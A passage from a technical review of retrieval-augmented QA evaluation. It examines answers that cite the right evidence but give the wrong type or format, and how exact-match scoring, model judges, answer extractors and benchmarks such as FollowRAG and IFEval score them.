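Part of this variation comes from the definition. An answer can count as a conversion failure only if the model cited passages that support the correct answer, which is impossible if the search never found them. On HotpotQA, the program labelled 11.5% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers as conversion failures with the full context and 3.0% with retrieved evidence. With retrieved evidence, the search had often failed already, so more of the errors went into other categories, and the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the model got better at writing down its answers.

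The annotators' disagreements add some uncertainty. One initially found 136 conversion failures and the other 120, but they settled on 110.

The main limitation is that the label also covers plain wrong answers such as "Netflix". The audit does not divide the 110 any further, so it does not measure how common answer-format misalignment is in the strict sense. The audit does show that people can recognise failures in which the cited evidence was good and the answer was not, and that such failures are common enough to study.

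### A 43.5% failure rate with an F1 of 0.975

On the 200 synthetic questions with retrieved evidence, the program labelled 87 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers (43.5%) as conversion failures. This seems to contradict the model's near-perfect average relaxed F1 of 0.975 in the same setting.

Both figures can be right because they use different standards for a correct answer. An average of 0.975 over 200 questions means that the model lost a total of about five points. Even if all of that loss fell on the 87 supposed failures, their average score would still be

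$$1 - \frac{5}{87} \approx 0.94.$$

At most five of the 87 answers could have scored zero, as "Yes" does when the reference answer is a name. The others must have fully or mostly matched the reference under the relaxed score, which ignores minor differences.

Xia explains that the success label is stricter than relaxed F1 because it also depends on the citations, but citations can't account for most of the gap, since the model's average citation score was also 0.975. The suffixes are the more likely reason. If a hypothetical reference were "Orion-17", the answer "Orion" could get full marks under relaxed F1 and still fail a stricter comparison because of a minor difference in surface format.

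The same problem probably affects a larger test, in which Gemma3-12B answered 3,200 synthetic questions with oracle evidence, meaning it was given only the right passages. The program recorded 1,747 successes and 1,453 conversion failures, a failure rate of 45%. Most of those 1,453 answers were probably correct in substance, because the model's relaxed F1 with oracle evidence was 0.990 on the 200 synthetic questions in the main study. The count is therefore poor evidence that the model has trouble turning evidence into answers.

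On HotpotQA, the conversion rates were lower but more believable, because real names and dates have no artificial suffixes. With the full context, they ranged from 3.5% of answers for Gemma3-12B to 11.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. However, the program that produced these rates matched human judgments only half the time.

### Wrong answers after a perfect search

*PRISM* provides a similar count without relying on the model's citations. It records whether the search found every annotated supporting passage and whether the answer matched the reference exactly. In the main version of the system, GPT-4o selected the passages and wrote the answer. The table includes MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four facts and are designed to prevent shortcuts.

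| Dataset | Share of mismatched answers with all evidence found | Share answered correctly when some evidence was missing |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 37.1% | 42.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.7% | 24.5% |
| MuSiQue | 53.6% | 15.2% |
| MultiHop-RAG | 12.9% | 64.3% |

The paper's text describes the figures in the first column as shares of the mismatched answers, but a table caption describes them as shares of the questions for which the search found everything. The text is probably right, because 97 of the 181 mismatches on MuSiQue is 53.6%.

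On HotpotQA, 45.8% of the answers to 500 questions failed to match, and 37.1% of those is about 85 answers, or 17% of all questions. That is an upper limit on how often this system could have had all the annotated evidence and given the wrong type of answer. The true figure is likely to be much lower, because the mismatches also include wrong names and correct answers with an extra word.

The scores show that many of the mismatches were partly right. When the system received only the annotated facts for HotpotQA, its EM was 64.8% and its F1 77.8%. The 13-point difference comes entirely from the 35.2% of answers that failed EM, so their average F1 was about 0.37. Since no answer can score above 1, more than a third of them must have shared at least one word with the reference. An answer such as "Yes" or "a technology company" would normally share no words with it.

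The MultiHop-RAG figures need particular caution because the published percentages are consistent with a total of only 31 mismatched answers, in which case 12.9% would be four answers. Comparison and temporal questions each accounted for 45.2% of the mismatches. Most questions of these two types in the dataset call for a yes or no answer, which may also help explain why the system so often answered correctly when some of the evidence was missing.

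### Small models with the answer in front of them

Smaller models have much more basic difficulties. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of mostly single-fact questions. For each of 756 questions in the main experiment, four of the models received a passage containing the reference answer.

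The study separated questions that a model could answer without a passage from those it could not. On questions it could not answer alone, the 3B model (3 billion parameters) gave an exact match for only 12.8% after receiving the passage, and the 7B model for 14.6%. Adding the passage also made the 7B model fail on 41.6% of the questions it had previously got right. Some of this loss may be due to how the replies were worded, since a reply that begins "According to the context" fails exact match even if it goes on to give the right answer.

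Pandey then used automatic rules to sort 2,588 failures from the four models. Annotators who reviewed 96 samples agreed with each other in 89% of cases, but Pandey does not report how often the rules' labels matched theirs. The main categories for the 3B model were as follows.

| Category | Share of the 3B model's failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 73% | Asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the model describes the peninsula as a body of water. |
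| Wrong entity | 8% | Asked who directed *Schindler's List*, it names Liam Neeson, who acted in it. |
| Refusal | 7% | It says that the context does not reveal who wrote the music for *Phantom of the Opera*. |
| Correct but verbose | 6% | It gives the date of the Eiffel Tower in a full sentence. |
| Partial match | 2% | It names Canberra as Australia's capital and adds when the city was chosen. |

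The last two categories are surface-format errors. Pandey estimates that accepting answers with these errors would raise the 7B model's score from 14.6% to about 21%, so long-winded answers explain only a small part of the failure.

The audit has no separate category for answers of the wrong type. The reply about Jutland is of the wrong type because it gives a description, also a false one, when the question asks for a country. The rules class it as irrelevant because it has no meaningful overlap with the passage, and they could easily class a bare "Yes" the same way. The 73% may therefore include an unknown number of wrong-type answers along with replies that ignored the passage.

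The passages were also weaker evidence than the annotated ones in Xia's study and *PRISM*. To count as oracle evidence, a passage only had to contain the reference answer as a string. A passage may mention Denmark without mentioning Jutland, and a 100-word passage will often lack one of the two facts that a HotpotQA question requires. For a yes/no question, the word "no" in a passage doesn't show that the answer is no. Some of the refusals, which made up 24% of the 7B model's failures, may have been reasonable responses to such passages. Removing the 15% of passages with the lowest relevance scores changed the results by at most one percentage point, but this does not show that the remaining passages contained enough information to answer the questions.

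### Factual answers to a different question

Leung and colleagues come closest to giving this failure its own category. They use the label "contextual misalignment" for factual replies that do not address the query. It is one of eight generation errors in their taxonomy, which divides RAG errors into 16 types across four stages: chunking, retrieval, reranking and generation.

The researchers ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine, and GPT-4o judged 832 of the answers to be wrong. A set of rules identified the stage responsible for each error. For example, the rules assigned an error to generation if more than half of the chunks needed for the answer had reached the generator. GPT-4o-mini then chose an error type ten times for each answer, and the most frequent choice became the label.

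The 14 answers labelled as contextual misalignment make up 1.7% of all errors and 5% of the 272 generation errors. It was the second most frequent label for another 18 answers. This suggests that factual but off-target answers are rare, at least in this system, though the labels are too unreliable to confirm this.

Leung and colleagues checked 406 of the answers by hand and confirmed that 377 (93%) were wrong, so the first step worked well. The automatic labels matched theirs for 57.8% of stages and for fewer than half of the error types. The rules attributed 122 of the 377 errors to generation and the researchers attributed 93, but they agreed on only 62. Repeating the choice of error type ten times did not solve the problem. GPT-4o-mini chose the same type all ten times for 388 of the 832 errors, but those choices could still be wrong.

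The 93 generation errors are 25% of the confirmed errors, a lower share than Xia and *PRISM* reported on most datasets. One reason is that the researchers assigned each error to the earliest stage where something went wrong. If the search missed a passage and the model also gave the wrong kind of answer, they counted it as a search error.

The researchers then improved the search by splitting documents at sentence boundaries and passing more chunks to the generator. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, but generation errors rose slightly, from 272 to 288, so their share of all wrong answers grew from 33% to 54%. Contextual misalignment fell from 14 cases to 8, although nobody had changed the generator. The labels are so unreliable that this difference could easily be noise.

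## How graders treat a right finding in the wrong form

Some of the failures in these audits come from the grader rather than the model. Xia's program, for example, labelled many answers as conversion failures even though they matched the reference under a looser score. Critics of string matching, the method behind EM and token F1, argue that it creates much of the apparent gap between finding the evidence and answering correctly. They have good evidence for this when answers contain extra words, but much less when answers are of the wrong type, an error that a lenient grader can hide.

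### Correct answers that fail exact match

Suppose the reference answer to a question about Panama is "Noriega" and a model replies "Manuel Noriega". The strings differ, so the reply scores 0 on EM. Its F1 is 0.67, because only one of its two words is in the reference. "Carlos Noriega", a different person, would get the same two scores.

Wordiness can affect F1 more than the quality of the system does. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) reports a test of GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. The model was given the whole conversation each time, and only the answer prompt changed. Its F1 was 18.7% with one published prompt, 36.1% with another and 52.9% with a prompt that asked for terse answers. The paper attributes the whole 34-point range to the length of the replies.

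Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, used model judges to regrade answers. Eight open models answered about 4,200 questions from four reading-comprehension datasets, including HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. A judge received the question, the passages, the reference answer and the model's reply, and had to accept any reply that matched the reference or was a valid alternative.

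The best of the three judges, Qwen 2.5 72B, accepted more than half of the EM failures for every answer type except dates, with the highest shares for jobs and places. On HotpotQA, the published scores for five of the models imply that it accepted 70% to 86% of their EM failures. Many of these replies were full sentences, such as "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made" where the reference was "2".

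Two of the researchers also marked 1,288 replies to 161 questions by hand. The judge's verdicts had an average correlation of 0.85 with theirs, compared with 0.40 for F1 and 0.22 for EM. The EM figure is probably too low, because the sample seems to contain unusually many answers that EM rejects. None of Llama 3.1 70B's replies in the sample matched the reference exactly, although the model's EM was 61.0% and 34.2% on two datasets, with roughly 1,000 questions taken from each.

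| Answer type | Replies checked by hand | Correlation of judge with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 16 | 1.000 |
| Number | 336 | 0.899 |
| Name | 464 | 0.862 |
| Other text | 160 | 0.862 |
| Place | 240 | 0.771 |
| Job | 72 | 0.352 |

The perfect score for dates is based on two questions, each answered by eight models. The score for jobs is low because the judge was more lenient than the humans. When asked which profession two men shared, one model listed five, including actor and singer. The judge accepted the list because it included the reference answer, "actor", but the human annotator rejected it because the question asked only for what the men had in common. Another question asked who had been involved in a syphilis study, and the reference answer was a person. The judge and the annotator both rejected the reply "The U.S. Public Health Service".

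The study's evidence against string matching mainly concerns surface format. It can't show how a judge would treat "Yes, both did" when the reference is "yes", because the researchers left out yes/no questions, reasoning that EM and F1 already handle them well. When a question asks for names, a bare "Yes" is wrong under string matching and should also be wrong under their judge's instructions.

Replacing string matching with a model helps only if the model is good at judging. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared graders on 6,122 human-checked samples, some of them short answers such as names and dates. On the short answers, two widely used rule-based programs were right 44.5% and 55.3% of the time, while GPT-4o was right 96.2% of the time. A model with only 0.5 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained for the task, reached 97.5%. But two older judge models, PandaLM-7B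 and JudgeLM-7B, scored 17.7% and 50.6%. The researchers had altered about 15% of the samples, partly to vary the wording of the final answer, so the rule-based programs may look somewhat worse here than they would on ordinary replies.

### Judge prompts that accept anything on the topic

Some model judges make the opposite error and accept answers that leave out what the question asked for. Benchmarks for agent memory, which test whether a system can recall facts from past conversations, often use a deliberately lenient prompt. *Cognis* (2026) reprints one and credits its approach to Mem0, a memory system for AI agents. The prompt instructs the judge to be generous and accept a reply that "touches on the same topic as the gold answer". Its example of a reference answer is "A shell necklace". Taken literally, this rule would accept "some jewellery" for that reference and "a technology company"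 for "Google".

Penfield Labs' blog post *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) describes a direct test of this weakness. The company generated a deliberately wrong answer on the right topic for each of LoCoMo's 1,540 questions and graded them with GPT-4o-mini, using the settings and prompts from published evaluations. The judge accepted 62.81% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date. The answers it accepted were vague ones that identified the topic but missed every detail. Generic labels are vague in the same way, though the test did not count them separately.

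Such answers may be less common from real systems than in a test designed to provoke the error. *EdgeMem* (2026) compares the lenient judge with a stricter one on 20,013 pairs of verdicts. The lenient judge accepted 17.7% of the answers that the strict judge rejected, and rejected only 0.1% of those that the strict judge accepted. Leniency raised the scores but did not change the ranking of the systems. The ranking could change if one system gave vaguer answers than the others.

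*LazyMem* (2026) reports almost the opposite of Penfield Labs' result. Human annotators checked a judge's verdicts on 3,768 LoCoMo answers from 12 methods and overturned 294 of them. The judge had rejected a correct answer in 293 of these cases and accepted a wrong one in the other. A stricter prompt would help explain this pattern, as would a lack of vague answers in the sample. The lenient prompt has been shown to accept wrong answers, but how much this affects published scores is uncertain.

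Errors in the answer key make those scores still harder to interpret. Penfield Labs found 99 faulty reference answers among LoCoMo's 1,540 and calculated that a perfect system would score about 93.6%. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report 93.70% for the best system they compared in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* A score that high suggests that the judge accepted some answers it should have rejected, or that the system sometimes gave the same wrong answer as the key.

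Some prompts are stricter. The one in *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) requires the judge to reject a wrong entity and any answer too vague to be equivalent to the reference, which would rule out most generic labels. *EdgeMem*'s strict prompt requires the judge to reject answers with only part of the required information, but to accept a reply that contains all the intermediate steps towards the reference answer. A reply that set out both companies' revenues and ended with "Yes" could still pass.

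A judge can agree well with humans overall and still have such gaps. In *EvalMem* (2026), a judge based on GPT-5 mini agreed with human labels on 96.7% of answers. The four verdicts that differed involved overlong answers that mixed the correct value with outdated details, hedged replies to unanswerable questions, and time expressions worded differently from the reference. A sample with few answers of the wrong type is weak evidence of how a judge would handle them.

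### HotpotQA's rule for yes and no

HotpotQA's rule against partial credit for "yes", "no" and "noanswer" in effect replaces F1 with exact match on yes/no questions.

Correct but wordy replies therefore get no credit. Yes/no questions make up 6.2% of the development set, so a model that answered all of them correctly in sentences such as "Yes, both are American" would average 6.2 F1 points lower than one that answered just "yes" or "no", because of format alone. Under ordinary F1, which gives such a reply 0.4, the gap would be only 3.7 points.

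When the reference answer is a name, a bare "Yes" or "No" scores 0 even without the rule, unless the name contains that word. For example, if the reference were the band No Doubt, "No" would score 0.67 under ordinary F1 and 0 under the rule.

To apply the rule, the code has to check whether the reply is a bare yes or no and the reference is something else. It therefore already detects this error, which nobody has counted, but scores it zero like any other wrong answer. Counting these cases separately would take only a few extra lines of code.

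### Contain-match scoring

Contain-match scoring, a looser kind of string matching, checks whether the reference appears anywhere in the reply. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it alongside a model judge. Contain-match accepts "Manuel Noriega" for "Noriega" and "Google reported higher revenue" for "Google", but rejects "Yes" and "a technology company".

It also accepts "either Netflix or Google" and "Google did not report higher revenue", since both contain the reference, "Google". It doesn't check whether the reference contains the answer, so "Noriega" fails if the reference is "Manuel Noriega". Short references cause particular trouble because a plain substring test would find "no" in "unknown" and "Norway" and accept either as a correct "no".

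Wei and colleagues sorted the answers that a judge had rejected on 1,000 MuSiQue questions into four categories, one of them for answers that contained the reference, which contain-match would have accepted. Subtracting the published shares of the other three categories leaves about 14% to 17% of each system's rejected answers in this one. The paper calls them "judge error", but some may be wrong answers that happen to contain the right words.

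### Extracting the answer from a longer reply

When a model reasons before it answers, the grader first has to find the final answer in the text. The simplest method uses regular expressions, which are search patterns such as "The answer is" followed by a letter. Another is to train a language model to pick it out.

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni et al., 2025) tested both methods on multiple-choice questions, where extraction should be easy because the answer is a single letter. Eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered 5,700 exam questions under four kinds of instruction. In the table, the model-based extractor is xFinder-Llama, and agreement is measured as Cohen's kappa with human annotators, who read 1,000 of the replies. A miss is a reply that matched no pattern.

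| Instructions | Agreement, patterns | Agreement, xFinder | Pattern misses | Accuracy, patterns | Accuracy, xFinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.907 | 0.958 | 5.5% | 57.8% | 59.7% |
| Reason step by step | 0.843 | 0.897 | 8.2% | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| Fixed answer format | 0.979 | 0.984 | 0.6% | 57.7% | 58.0% |
| Five worked examples | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.8% | 60.3% | 60.7% |

A fixed format makes grading reliable but seems to lower accuracy somewhat. When xFinder extracted the answers, models that reasoned freely scored 2.3 points higher than models with a fixed format. This gain disappeared when search patterns extracted the answers, because the patterns missed 8.2% of the freely written replies. With xFinder, the gain was 3.6 points on science and mathematics questions, but there was none on humanities questions.

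The trade-off has exceptions. Models that saw five worked examples learned the format from them and scored at least as well overall as models that reasoned step by step, although step-by-step reasoning still did better in science and mathematics. All the models were small, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current models.

Molfese and colleagues also found systematic errors in model-based extraction. In one reply, the reasoning was that most Venus figurines came from Europe, but the final answer was "B. Africa". Human annotators judged that such replies had no valid answer, but xFinder usually assigned them a letter. To measure this, the researchers built 1,000 replies whose final answer contradicted the reasoning and 1,000 that argued for several answers. xFinder-Llama correctly reported no valid answer for 1.9% of the first set and 10.9% of the second. The smaller xFinder-Qwen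 did so for less than 1% of each set.

The extractor may even answer the question itself. The researchers gave it ambiguous replies that did not settle on any option, so the correct output was always "no valid answer". When xFinder-Llama chose a letter anyway, it was the right answer to the question in 68% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset and the wording. Random guessing among four options would be right about 25% of the time. A grader that does this could mark a model's unusable final answer as correct, and the results would not show the failure.

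### Scoring with and without the required format

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, propose a way to separate accuracy from format compliance without reading every reply. Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the reply to question $i$ of $n$, $y_i$ the reference, and $F_C(\hat{y}_i)$ equal to 1 if the reply satisfies the format requirement $C$ and 0 if it does not. The format-following score is the percentage of replies that comply:

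$$FI_C = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_C(\hat{y}_i).$$

Let $E$ be the ordinary measure of correctness, such as accuracy, and $\mathrm{Ext}_C$ the program that extracts the answer. The systematic score gives credit only to replies that are both correct and in the required format:

$$SysE = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E\big(y_i, \mathrm{Ext}_C(\hat{y}_i)\big)\, F_C(\hat{y}_i).$$

The true score ignores compliance. It assumes a perfect extractor that can find the answer in any reply:

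$$TrueE = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E\big(y_i, \mathrm{OracExt}_C(\hat{y}_i)\big).$$

No such extractor exists, so Do and colleagues estimate the true score by dividing the systematic score by the share of replies that complied:

$$EstTrueE = SysE \cdot \frac{100}{FI_C} \quad \text{if } FI_C \neq 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

This estimate is simply the accuracy among the compliant replies. Format bias is then the variance of the estimates over $k$ formats, where $\mu$ is their mean:

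$$BiasF = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(EstTrueE_j - \mu\big)^2.$$

In one experiment, GPT-3.5 had to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, with only the letter or the text of its chosen option.

| Required answer | Compliant replies ($FI_C$) | $SysE$ | $EstTrueE$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 96.56% | 66.20% | 68.55% |
| Option text | 23.17% | 12.71% | 54.85% |

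For option text, the estimated accuracy is 12.71 × 100 / 23.17, or about 54.85%. Under strict grading, the two formats differ by 53.5 percentage points, but their estimated accuracies differ by only 13.7 points, so roughly three quarters of the apparent loss comes from replies that broke the format rule. The two estimates average 61.70% and each is 6.85 points from that mean, so the format bias is 6.85², or about 46.9 squared percentage points.

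The estimate depends on the compliant replies being typical of all replies. They may not be, for instance if a model follows the format more often on easy questions. In the option-text condition, 76.83% of replies did not comply, and the calculation does not measure how many of those were correct. The true score could be anywhere from 12.71%, if none were correct, to 89.54%, if all were.

Do and colleagues also derive the minimum compliance rate needed for a reliable estimate. With 200 questions, an accuracy near 50% and a margin of error of five points, that minimum is about 66%. The minimum falls as the number of questions grows, so the option-text estimate counts as reliable with a compliance rate of 23.17%. However, the formula covers only random sampling error. If the compliant replies are untypical, adding more questions would not correct the estimate.

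When no reply follows the required format, the method sets the estimate to zero, which can be badly misleading. Llama-3.1-8B never gave option text in the required format on MMLU when told not to explain its answers, so its estimated accuracy was 0%. When it reasoned step by step, 60.95% of its replies followed the format and the estimate was 47.66%.

### Four scores for one answer

The method of Do and colleagues scores correctness separately from format, but a single compliance score doesn't show whether a reply gave the wrong type of answer or left out a tag. A grader for answer-format misalignment would need separate scores for evidence, content, answer type and surface format. The table shows these scores for the five replies about Netflix and Google, assuming the model had both revenue figures and the instructions asked for only the answer, not a full sentence.

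| Reply | Evidence | Content | Answer type | Surface format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | right | right | right | right |
| Yes | right | unknown | wrong | right |
| a technology company | right | unknown | wrong | right |
| Google reported higher revenue | right | right | right | wrong |
| Netflix | right | wrong | right | right |

The evidence score requires a record of the passages the model received and annotations of the ones it needed, so a judge that sees only the reply and the reference can't provide it. A model judge can provide the content score, but it can't tell from a bare "Yes" which company the model identified. It would also need the model's reasoning, and if the model concluded "Google" there, the judge would have to record that conclusion while leaving the final answer as "Yes".

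The question determines what type of answer is needed, and checking an answer's type means checking how specific it is as well as what kind of thing it names. *GraphSkillAA* (Shang, Ge and Guo, 2026) treats these as two linked checks in a system that gives models written procedures for answering questions. One example question asks what type of vessel the nuclear-powered Nautilus was. "Ship" is a type of vessel, so it passes a check on kind alone, but the evidence supports the more specific answer "submarine".

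A short program can usually check surface format if someone has stated the requirement. FollowRAG, a benchmark for instruction following in RAG, scores such requirements separately from whether the answer is correct. If nobody had asked for a bare answer, "Google reported higher revenue" would contain no error.

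## FollowRAG: instruction following tested together with retrieval

FollowRAG, released in 2024, brought program-checked instructions to RAG. A bare "Yes" to a question that asks for a name can get full marks for instruction following, and for correctness it is scored like any other wrong answer.

### Constraints that a program can check

The method comes from IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) presented in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Because human graders are slow and expensive and model judges can be biased, IFEval tests only verifiable constraints, which are instructions that a short program can check. "Write 450 to 500 words" is verifiable, but "write with a funny tone" is not, because people disagree about what is funny. The benchmark has 25 types of constraint and 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints.

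One type limits how often a word may appear. If the instruction is to use the word "Borgia" fewer than four times, the check could be as simple as this:

```python
def fewer_than(reply, word, limit):
    return reply.lower().count(word.lower()) < limit
```

The function puts everything in lower case, counts how often the word occurs and returns "true" if the count is below the limit. It ignores everything else in the reply.

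IFEval reports two kinds of pass rate. Suppose there are $N$ prompts and prompt $i$ has $n_i$ constraints. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the reply meets constraint $j$ of prompt $i$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{instruction level} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j c_{ij}}{\sum_i n_i}, \qquad \text{prompt level} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i} c_{ij}.$$

The instruction-level rate is the share of all constraints that the model met, and the prompt-level rate is the share of prompts on which it met every constraint. If a model is given two prompts with two constraints each, and meets both constraints in the first but only one in the second, it scores 75% at the instruction level and 50% at the prompt level.

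Even a simple check can reject a correct reply. If a model is told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts the sentence in bold, the formatting marks would make a plain string comparison fail. IFEval therefore also has a loose version of each rate. It checks eight versions of the reply, with and without the formatting marks, the first line and the last line, and accepts the reply if any version passes. This can accept a reply that breaks the constraint, since removing a line may bring an overlong reply under its word limit. In 2023, GPT-4 met 83.6% of the constraints under the strict rules and 85.4% under the loose ones. Its prompt-level rates were 76.9% and 79.3%.

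IFEval does not check whether a reply answers the question. One of its prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests a name, a location and a year, and sets a limit of 487 words. IFEval checks only the word limit, so a reply of "Yes" would pass.

### How FollowRAG builds and scores its items

Dong, Song and colleagues (2024) introduced FollowRAG in *Toward General Instruction-Following Alignment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. FollowRAG has about 2,800 items based on four question-answering datasets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and WebQuestionsSP (questions about facts in a large database). About 900 items have one constraint, 900 have two, 500 have three and 500 have four.

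To build an item, the researchers took a question, drew constraint types at random and checked them for conflicts. GPT-4o then worded each constraint and supplied the values the checking program needs, such as a word limit. A model combined the question and constraints into one natural-sounding paragraph, and the researchers added the retrieved passages. The 22 constraint types fall into six groups.

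| Group | What the constraints control |
|---|---|
| Keywords | words to include, leave out or use a certain number of times |
| Length | number of words, sentences or paragraphs |
| Format | JSON, quotation marks, commas, language, repeating the question |
| Structure | title, sections, highlights, bullet points, placeholders |
| Case | all capitals, all lower case, number of capitalised words |
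| Position | closing phrase, postscript, first word of a paragraph |

The instruction score in the main results is the loose instruction-level pass rate from IFEval.

Exact match no longer works for the other score, because a reply that follows the instructions often cannot match the reference. One item asks where the German city of Fulda is and why it matters. The reply must have five paragraphs and at least 100 words, begin with "Abbey", include a postscript and end with "Stay safe and take care". One reference answer is "Hesse, Germany". Any reply that meets the constraints gets an EM of 0, and its token F1 can't exceed about 0.04, because at most two of its 100 or more words count as matches. Some constraints don't prevent a match. For example, the grader removes quotation marks around an answer when it normalises the text.

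Dong and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o judge correctness, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one. They instructed it to ignore format, language, case and length, and not to deduct points for extra information. To save money, they had it score only 100 replies per dataset for each model. Its scores on 90 replies correlated at 0.96 with a human annotator's.

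The two scores can differ on the same reply. One question asks for the team colours of the Dallas Cowboys, in lower case and in JSON. A model that gave all the colours in JSON but capitalised them scored 1 for correctness and 0.5 for instruction following. Another model replied "Royal blue" and scored 0.5 for correctness, because the correct answer is a list. The benchmark ListQA tests list answers directly.

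Dong and colleagues average the two scores, so a model that followed every instruction but got every answer wrong would average 50%. They don't report how many replies were both correct and compliant, which Do and colleagues' systematic score measures.

### Training on synthetic constraints

Dong and colleagues also developed VIF-RAG, a four-step method for producing training data in which questions come with both passages and constraints.

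1. A person writes 60 simple constraints. GPT-4 rates how well random combinations of them fit together, and the method discards those that score below 8 out of 10.
2. GPT-4 rewords the constraints many times. For each version, it also writes several checking programs and test cases, and the method drops constraints for which the programs and test cases largely disagree.
3. The method attaches the remaining constraints to about 40,000 questions with retrieved passages and 60,000 prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations.
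4. GPT-4 writes several replies to each. An example survives only if at least one reply passes more than half of the checking programs and GPT-4 rates the constraint as compatible with the question.

The researchers trained four open models on this data. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on the same amount of question-answering and conversation data without the added constraints. The table gives the instruction score followed by the correctness score, both in per cent.

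| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | VIF-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 5.2 / 13.0 | 15.0 / 64.6 | 42.2 / 64.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.8 / 29.0 | 19.3 / 58.3 | 47.4 / 57.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 28.2 / 36.5 | 14.7 / 54.9 | 36.2 / 56.1 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 32.9 / 41.9 | 19.8 / 56.1 | 39.2 / 58.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made all four models much better at answering questions, but three of them got worse at following instructions. They did not lose the ability in general, since the same training raised Mistral-7B's loose instruction-level rate from 27.0% to 45.7% on IFEval, which has no passages. The decline probably occurred because the question-answering data taught the models to give a short, bare answer whenever they saw passages, whatever else the prompt requested.

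VIF-RAG roughly doubled or tripled the instruction scores compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while overall correctness hardly changed. But on the multi-hop questions from HotpotQA, correctness fell in three of the four models, with the largest drop in Llama3-8B, from 52.5% to 46.0%. With only 100 judged replies per dataset, differences of this size could be due to chance.

Even after VIF-RAG training, Mistral-7B met all the constraints in only 27.1% of items under the loose rules and 18.5% under the strict ones. Every model did worse as the number of constraints rose from one to three. With three constraints, the VIF-RAG model met all of them under the strict rules in only slightly more than 5% of items.

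Adding passages had a similar effect. The instruction scores of the ordinarily fine-tuned models fell by more than 6% with one passage instead of none, and Qwen1.5-14B's fell by more than 10% with ten. The VIF-RAG models lost less than 3% with the first passage, then stayed fairly stable. This is some of the clearest evidence that passages weaken the effect of instructions. Length can't be the whole explanation, because most passages were only about 100 words long and the first one already caused a sharp drop. Including any passage may have been enough to trigger the habit of answering briefly.

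Dong and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the checking programs, Mistral-7B's instruction score on Natural Questions fell by 8.1 points and its correctness by only 0.4. Without the compatibility checks, its instruction score fell by 4.0 points and its correctness by 10.3. Some constraints, such as a ten-token limit on a biography of Barack Obama, leave no room for a proper answer. Training on many examples like this may teach a model to satisfy the constraint at the expense of answering the question.

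### A "Yes" that passes every check

None of the 22 constraint types concerns the kind of answer a question calls for. Suppose a user asks "Which company reported higher revenue, Netflix or Google?" and wants the reply in English, in lower case and without commas. The reply "yes" meets all three constraints but names neither company.

The same can happen with a published FollowRAG item. The question is which infamous character became Pope Alexander VI, and the reply must be in double quotation marks and use the word "Borgia" fewer than four times. Dong and colleagues report the replies and scores in the first two rows below. The other replies are invented, with the scores they should get under the benchmark's rules.

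| Reply | Quotation marks | "Borgia" fewer than 4 times | Instruction score | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rodrigo Borgia" | pass | pass | 1 | 1 |
| Rodrigo Borgia | fail | pass | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Yes" | pass | pass | 1 | 0 |
| "a cardinal" | pass | pass | 1 | 0 or 0.5 |
| "Cesare Borgia" | pass | pass | 1 | 0 |

"Yes" in quotation marks gets a higher instruction score than the correct name without them. The judge should reject "Yes", but the resulting scores, 1 for the instruction and 0 from the judge, are the same as for the wrong name "Cesare Borgia" (the pope's son).

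Partial credit may hide some answers of the wrong kind. When asked where Fulda is and why it matters, one model wrote only "Abbey of Fulda". The answer names an institution and does not give the city's location, but it got 0.5 for correctness.

Very short replies are also more likely to pass many of the checks. A single word can't exceed a length limit, contain a comma or overuse a keyword, and it is unlikely to include a forbidden word. A bare "Yes" would fail constraints that set a minimum length or require a particular keyword, but a model could satisfy them by adding words without giving the name.

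One of IFEval's constraint types, "Answer with one of the following options", could catch the error. With the options "Netflix" and "Google", a bare "Yes" would fail. FollowRAG's list matches IFEval's except that it lacks this type and two others. Dong and colleagues say that they left out constraints irrelevant to RAG, but they don't explain why they left out this one. Restoring it would help only with questions that come with a list of options. Most questions imply the answer type through a word such as "who" or "which", but the checking programs in these benchmarks test only separate instructions.

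### Successors from 2025 and 2026

IFEval soon became too easy, partly because developers trained their models on its constraint types. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. *STAIF* (2026), a study of training methods, reports strict prompt-level rates for GPT-4.1 of 87.8% on IFEval and 38.7% on IFBench. Since FollowRAG uses IFEval's constraint types, a high score on it could also reflect familiarity with them.

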